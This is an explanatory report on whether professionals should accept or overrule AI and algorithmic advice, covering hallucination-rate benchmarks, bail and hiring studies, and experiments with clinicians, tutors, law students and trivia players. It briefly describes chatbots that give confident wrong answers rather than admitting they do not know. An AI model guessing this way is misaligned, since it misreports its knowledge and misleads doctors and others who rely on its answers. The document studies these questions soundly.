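Doctors have reason to worry that chatbots make things up, but how much reason depends on the chatbot. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, consists of factual questions in six areas, including health and law. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly for which it gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or an admission that it doesn't know. In effect, the rate measures how often a model guesses when it should hold back.

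The rates vary widely between models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. The rate leaves out every question that the model got right, and Astra gets more right than any of the other three. What a doctor wants to know is how often an answer is wrong once the model has given one, which a little arithmetic can estimate:

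| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessed on the rest | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 14–24% |

(The last column ignores partial answers. The 65% for Opus follows from its net score, which appears to be right answers minus wrong ones. Astra's accuracy must lie between that of Opus and the 79% of Claude Fable 5.2, the only model ahead of it.)

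Suppose a doctor who is right 90% of the time on some kind of factual question gets a different answer from the model. If the model is Argon, it is about 2.6 times as likely to be right as the doctor, so the doctor should accept its answer. If the model is GPT-6.2 Astra, the doctor is between 1.4 and 2.9 times as likely to be right as the model, so rejecting its answer is reasonable, even though the doctor knows no more than in the first case. However, Argon would more often have given no answer, and a doctor who knew nothing about the subject might have learned more from Astra.

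A doctor's experience with a model also goes out of date quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6 Astra's successor was 59%. The firm revised the test in between, but GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on both versions, so the revision probably doesn't explain the rise. Changing the reasoning setting can also change the rate, which was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on high and 4% on medium.

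A low guessing rate doesn't guarantee that a model knows much, either, because a model that declined to answer every question would score zero. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, among the models with the lowest rates, at 8%.

These figures concern isolated facts, whereas diagnosis mostly means reasoning from patient details that are already provided. A model that guesses at obscure facts may still be excellent at diagnosing a man's toe pain. Its guessing rate is a good reason to check a drug dose it gives from memory, but a much weaker reason to dismiss its diagnosis.

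### What a physician could have known in 2023

The physicians in the 2024 diagnostic trial had much less information for judging the AI's advice. GPT-4 was released on March 14, 2023, according to the research organization Epoch AI, about eight months before the trial began. Most participants had little experience with such models. A physician who followed the news might have read that GPT-4 did well on medical exam questions and that chatbots sometimes invent facts, but could not have worked out from this how often GPT-4 would be right about a difficult case with a full history and laboratory results.

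The trial's vignettes were unpublished, so nobody could have looked up how well the AI performed on them, and its score surprised even the researchers. A single session also gave physicians little chance to learn from experience how accurate it was.

A physician who is right 75% of the time and thinks GPT-4 is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate should expect it to be right 75% of the time too. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, so the physician could reasonably go either way. If GPT-4 was actually 90% accurate, the physician would still be wrong three times as often as right when rejecting its advice. Rodman's remark that doctors didn't listen when the AI disagreed could therefore be accurate even if many of their decisions were reasonable.

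This defense applies to a physician who weighed the advice and had no way to settle the question, but not to one who dismissed a surprising diagnosis without comparing it with the findings. The physician had the whole vignette and could have checked any reasons GPT-4 gave against it in a minute or two.

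## Whether professionals reject the right advice in practice

Outside a study, professionals may overrule an algorithm because they have information it lacks. A judge or a manager, for instance, may have noticed something about a person that was not in the algorithm's data. If overrides draw on such information, they should turn out better than the algorithm's recommendations would have.

Two groups of economists checked whether professionals reject the right advice by looking at what later happened to defendants and new employees. Their algorithms scored each case from a fixed set of facts and, unlike chatbots, couldn't take in anything else the person deciding knew. Private information should therefore be more useful to a judge who overrides such a score than to a doctor, who can share it with a chatbot.

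### Judges who overrule a risk score

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. The paper calls either outcome misconduct. For each case, the judge saw risk scores from 1 to 6, based on facts such as age and criminal record, and a recommendation to release or detain.

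The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges released the defendant in 54% of those cases, and they detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released. Overall, they overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases.

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done. Leaving those defendants out would bias the comparison. Suppose a judge is good at spotting danger and detains the ten riskiest of 100 defendants with low scores. The other 90 will mostly behave well, and the algorithm, which would have released all 100, will look safer than it is. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants would have committed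 misconduct.

The researchers got around this by using the court's schedule. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them nearly at random, and all the judges saw similar defendants on average. But some judges released far more defendants than others. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a lenient judge is not necessarily bad at telling who is risky.

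Although the judges had the algorithm's advice, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under their decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% of all judges (with a standard error of 14 points) would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

Experienced judges may have done worse than chance at choosing whom to detain. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Judges detained 17% of defendants, so if both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and the judges were jailing people who were, on average, safer than those they released. But this result depends heavily on the estimated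 rate for all defendants. If that rate were one point higher, which is within the margin of error, the 9% would become about 15%, and the judges would have been choosing more or less at random.

The main result is more secure. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. The result also doesn't seem to be explained by judges pursuing a different goal, such as preventing serious crime at the expense of more missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

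The judges had private information. Their reports mentioned things the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness, signs of mental illness and details of the charge. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably lay in how they used their private information. To test this, the researchers built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were adding something useful. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that their private information mostly added noise.

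In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably. But the differences between judges were not just luck, since a judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

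These judges used less private information than a doctor at the bedside would have. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Angelova and colleagues also cite two studies of medical guidelines. One found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. But the other found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

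### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The 445 managers in the study could see the ratings but didn't have to follow them.

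The researchers judged each hire mainly by how long the person stayed, because turnover was these firms' main problem. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

Managers made an exception when they hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, they made 22% of the possible exceptions. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner. Their stays were 6% to 7% shorter when the manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average. If managers had made exceptions because they had spotted something in an interview, these workers should have stayed longer. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with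 an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation higher.

Here the missing outcomes are those of applicants who weren't hired. Hoffman and colleagues partly filled this gap by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants who had been passed over for a yellow one stayed in the job about 4% longer than the yellow one, a difference that could be due to chance. Those passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red one. This comparison probably overstates how long passed-over applicants would stay, because it includes only those whom a manager eventually chose, and those who were never hired might have left sooner.

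The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would look as if they had overruled the test. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where such cases are less likely. Managers also don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work. In the six firms that recorded hourly output, the researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

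Hoffman and colleagues don't report how many managers beat the test. They mainly compare managers who often overruled it with managers who rarely did, and no firm hired by the test alone. Some managers may therefore have had the same kind of skill as the best judges. The study shows only that managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can seldom tell from court and personnel records whether a particular recommendation was right. In an experiment, they know the answer to every case, so they can see separately how people respond to good and bad advice.

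Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyzed five public datasets to measure how much people's performance suffers when AI advice is bad. One came from the skin-lesion study by Küper and colleagues, whose 223 participants had an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology. (The two Lyndsay syndrome experiments also had 223 physicians in total, but they were different people.)

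The dermatologists rejected most advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong (an average RAIR of 0.10 and RSR of 0.85). Yet on the five images for which the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51% before the advice to 44% after it. Accepting even a little advice on such images lowers accuracy, because wrong advice can rarely correct an error. The dermatologists kept about 85% of their initially correct answers, which alone would give an accuracy of 43%, and they corrected a few errors that they had shared with the AI.

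In the original study, the AI's advice led the dermatologists to correct 139 wrong answers and give up 82 right ones. The little wrong advice they accepted therefore undid more than half of the benefit of the right advice, even though the AI was usually right.

Physicians trained to use AI can also make errors by following its advice. Qazi's team in Pakistan tested this in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training, like those in the team's other trial. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

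Physicians who received the unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the flawed ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They chose the right top diagnosis in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The flawed advice contained errors for only half of the vignettes, so if it did no harm on the others, physicians lost about 28 points where it was wrong. Physicians could have ignored the advice, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

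These physicians clearly didn't dismiss the AI's advice by habit. But the trial had no group without AI, so the flawed advice may still have been better than none. Accepting bad advice also can't by itself make physicians perform worse than the AI that gave it.

Experience offers some protection against bad advice. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

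### Tutors, law students and trivia players

Studies in other fields have found everything from a clear shortfall to teams that beat their AI:

| Study | Who decided | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 47 trained tutors | 69.6% | 70.3% | 80% | 9.7 |
| Tutoring | 48 members of the public | 71.4% | 74.2% | 80% | 5.8 |
| Court review | 66 law students | 88.4% | 93.7% | 92.7% | −1.0 |
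| Trivia | 23 experienced players | 42.8% | 81.7% | 59.4% | −22.3 |

(The tutoring figures are for advice without an explanation. The court figures are averages over seven legal requirements. The trivia figure for AI alone assumes that a team picks one of its two AIs at random.)

The tutoring study, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), asked tutors and members of the public whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort rather than ability. GPT-4 gave its verdict, which was right 80% of the time. When it was right, tutors answered wrongly in 20.6% of cases and the public in 13.4%. When it was wrong, tutors made the same mistake in 66.0% of cases and the public in 75.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that experts rely on AI too little and novices too much.

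The "experts" in this study had an average age of 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the public. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who really are better at a task. It may show that training makes people more confident in their own judgment even when it hasn't made them more accurate. The study also didn't record AI-assisted participants' answers before they saw the AI's advice, so some of the errors it counts as over-reliance would have happened anyway. Without AI, both groups got about half of those same cases wrong.

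The law students reviewed requests for default judgments. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the other side by default, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 of these requests in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that assesses whether a case meets each requirement and cites the supporting passages in the filings. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant.

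Students with the assistant were more accurate than those without it and about 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes and matched or beat its accuracy on six of the seven requirements, although their small overall lead over it could be due to chance. One requirement was that the evidence had to support the amount of debt claimed, and 14 of the 204 reviews involved a case that failed it. Based on the published rates, students without the assistant correctly rejected 11 cases on this ground and wrongly rejected about 26, while students with it correctly rejected 12 and wrongly rejected about 9.

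Court staff might do better or worse than the students. They know the work, but they have less than half the time the students had, and a hurried reviewer might skip checking a citation.

The trivia players relied on AI most successfully. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which teams agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs and then gave a final answer. When their first answer was wrong, teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in only 3.9% of cases, compared with 36% for the physicians in the CORA study. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. Always picking the better of a team's two AIs, which no team could have done in practice, would have scored 77.6%, about four points below the teams.

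Two features of the tournament made this easier. The organizers chose questions on which people and AIs had different strengths, so there was more to gain from combining them. The players also often knew when they were unsure, whereas a doctor with a wrong diagnosis usually doesn't. In about half of the cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in it, and then they took an AI's answer 96% of the time.

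Players who had an opinion could be stubborn about it. When one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. A chatbot that repeats a diagnosis a doctor wrongly suspects could likewise keep the doctor from adopting the right one.

### More trust or better judgment

If professionals who reject too much good advice start trusting the AI more, they will also accept more bad advice unless they can tell the two apart. In the tutoring study, adding a written explanation to GPT-4's verdict reduced tutors' error rate from 20.6% to 15.6% when the verdict was right, but raised it from 66.0% to 75.0% when the verdict was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

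Comparing people's RAIR with 1 − RSR, the rate at which they give up a right answer for wrong advice, shows how well they tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts advice at random will have the same rate for both.

| Participants | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists judging skin lesions | 10% | 15% | −5 |
| Nonexperts judging art | 31% | 33% | −3 |
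| Members of the public judging hotel reviews, AI verdict only | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| Members of the public judging hotel reviews, with explanation | 39% | 31% | 8 |
| Physicians with CORA | 64% | 35% | 29 |

(The figures for skin lesions and art come from Liu's reanalysis. Differences may not match because of rounding.)

By this measure, the dermatologists showed no sign of telling good advice from bad. The slider hid partial shifts toward the AI, which makes their figures less reliable, but they should still have been more willing to change wrong answers than right ones. The CORA physicians did much better, perhaps because they could read the passages behind each answer.

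The art study suggests that people who resist bad advice often resist advice in general. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation was weaker among the dermatologists, who accepted so little advice, right or wrong, that they had less room to differ from one another.

Trusting the AI more can still improve accuracy if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the professional. In the dermatologists' disagreements with the AI, only the AI was right in 1,384 cases and only the dermatologist in 569. If the dermatologists had accepted both right and wrong advice 30 percentage points more often, they would have corrected about 415 more errors but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 171 more cases. Their overall accuracy would have risen by about 4.6 points. With a weaker AI, the gain would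 shrink or disappear.

People can also keep trusting an AI after its advice gets worse. In a chess dataset that Liu reanalyzed, the AI's advice went from 80% right to 20% right partway through. People's share of good moves fell from 70% to 21%, then recovered to only 33% by the last five trials.

Outside the laboratory, bail judges have also followed an algorithm more often without getting better results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced reelection. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

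Teaching people to judge their own performance more accurately may not be enough either. In another of Liu's datasets, a tutorial on logical reasoning questions made participants' estimates of their own scores more accurate but had no clear effect on how often they were right when the AI was wrong (a change of −1.4 points, confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

The clearest sign of people getting better at telling right advice from wrong comes from the trivia tournament. When a team's two AIs disagreed, the players chose the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% of the time in later rounds. They had seen which AIs were right, and they dropped or muted the ones that did poorly. Each round had its own theme, so some of the improvement could be due to easier choices.

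The law students also judged the assistant's advice well, catching most of its mistakes without rejecting much good advice. The citations probably helped, because a quoted sentence is quick to check. But no group used the assistant without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations made the difference.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), participants recruited online saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers instead of one, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, although the second increase could be due to chance. They accepted more good advice without doing worse on the questions the model got wrong. However, their accuracy on those questions could not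 have fallen far, because they had answered only 28% of them correctly without help.
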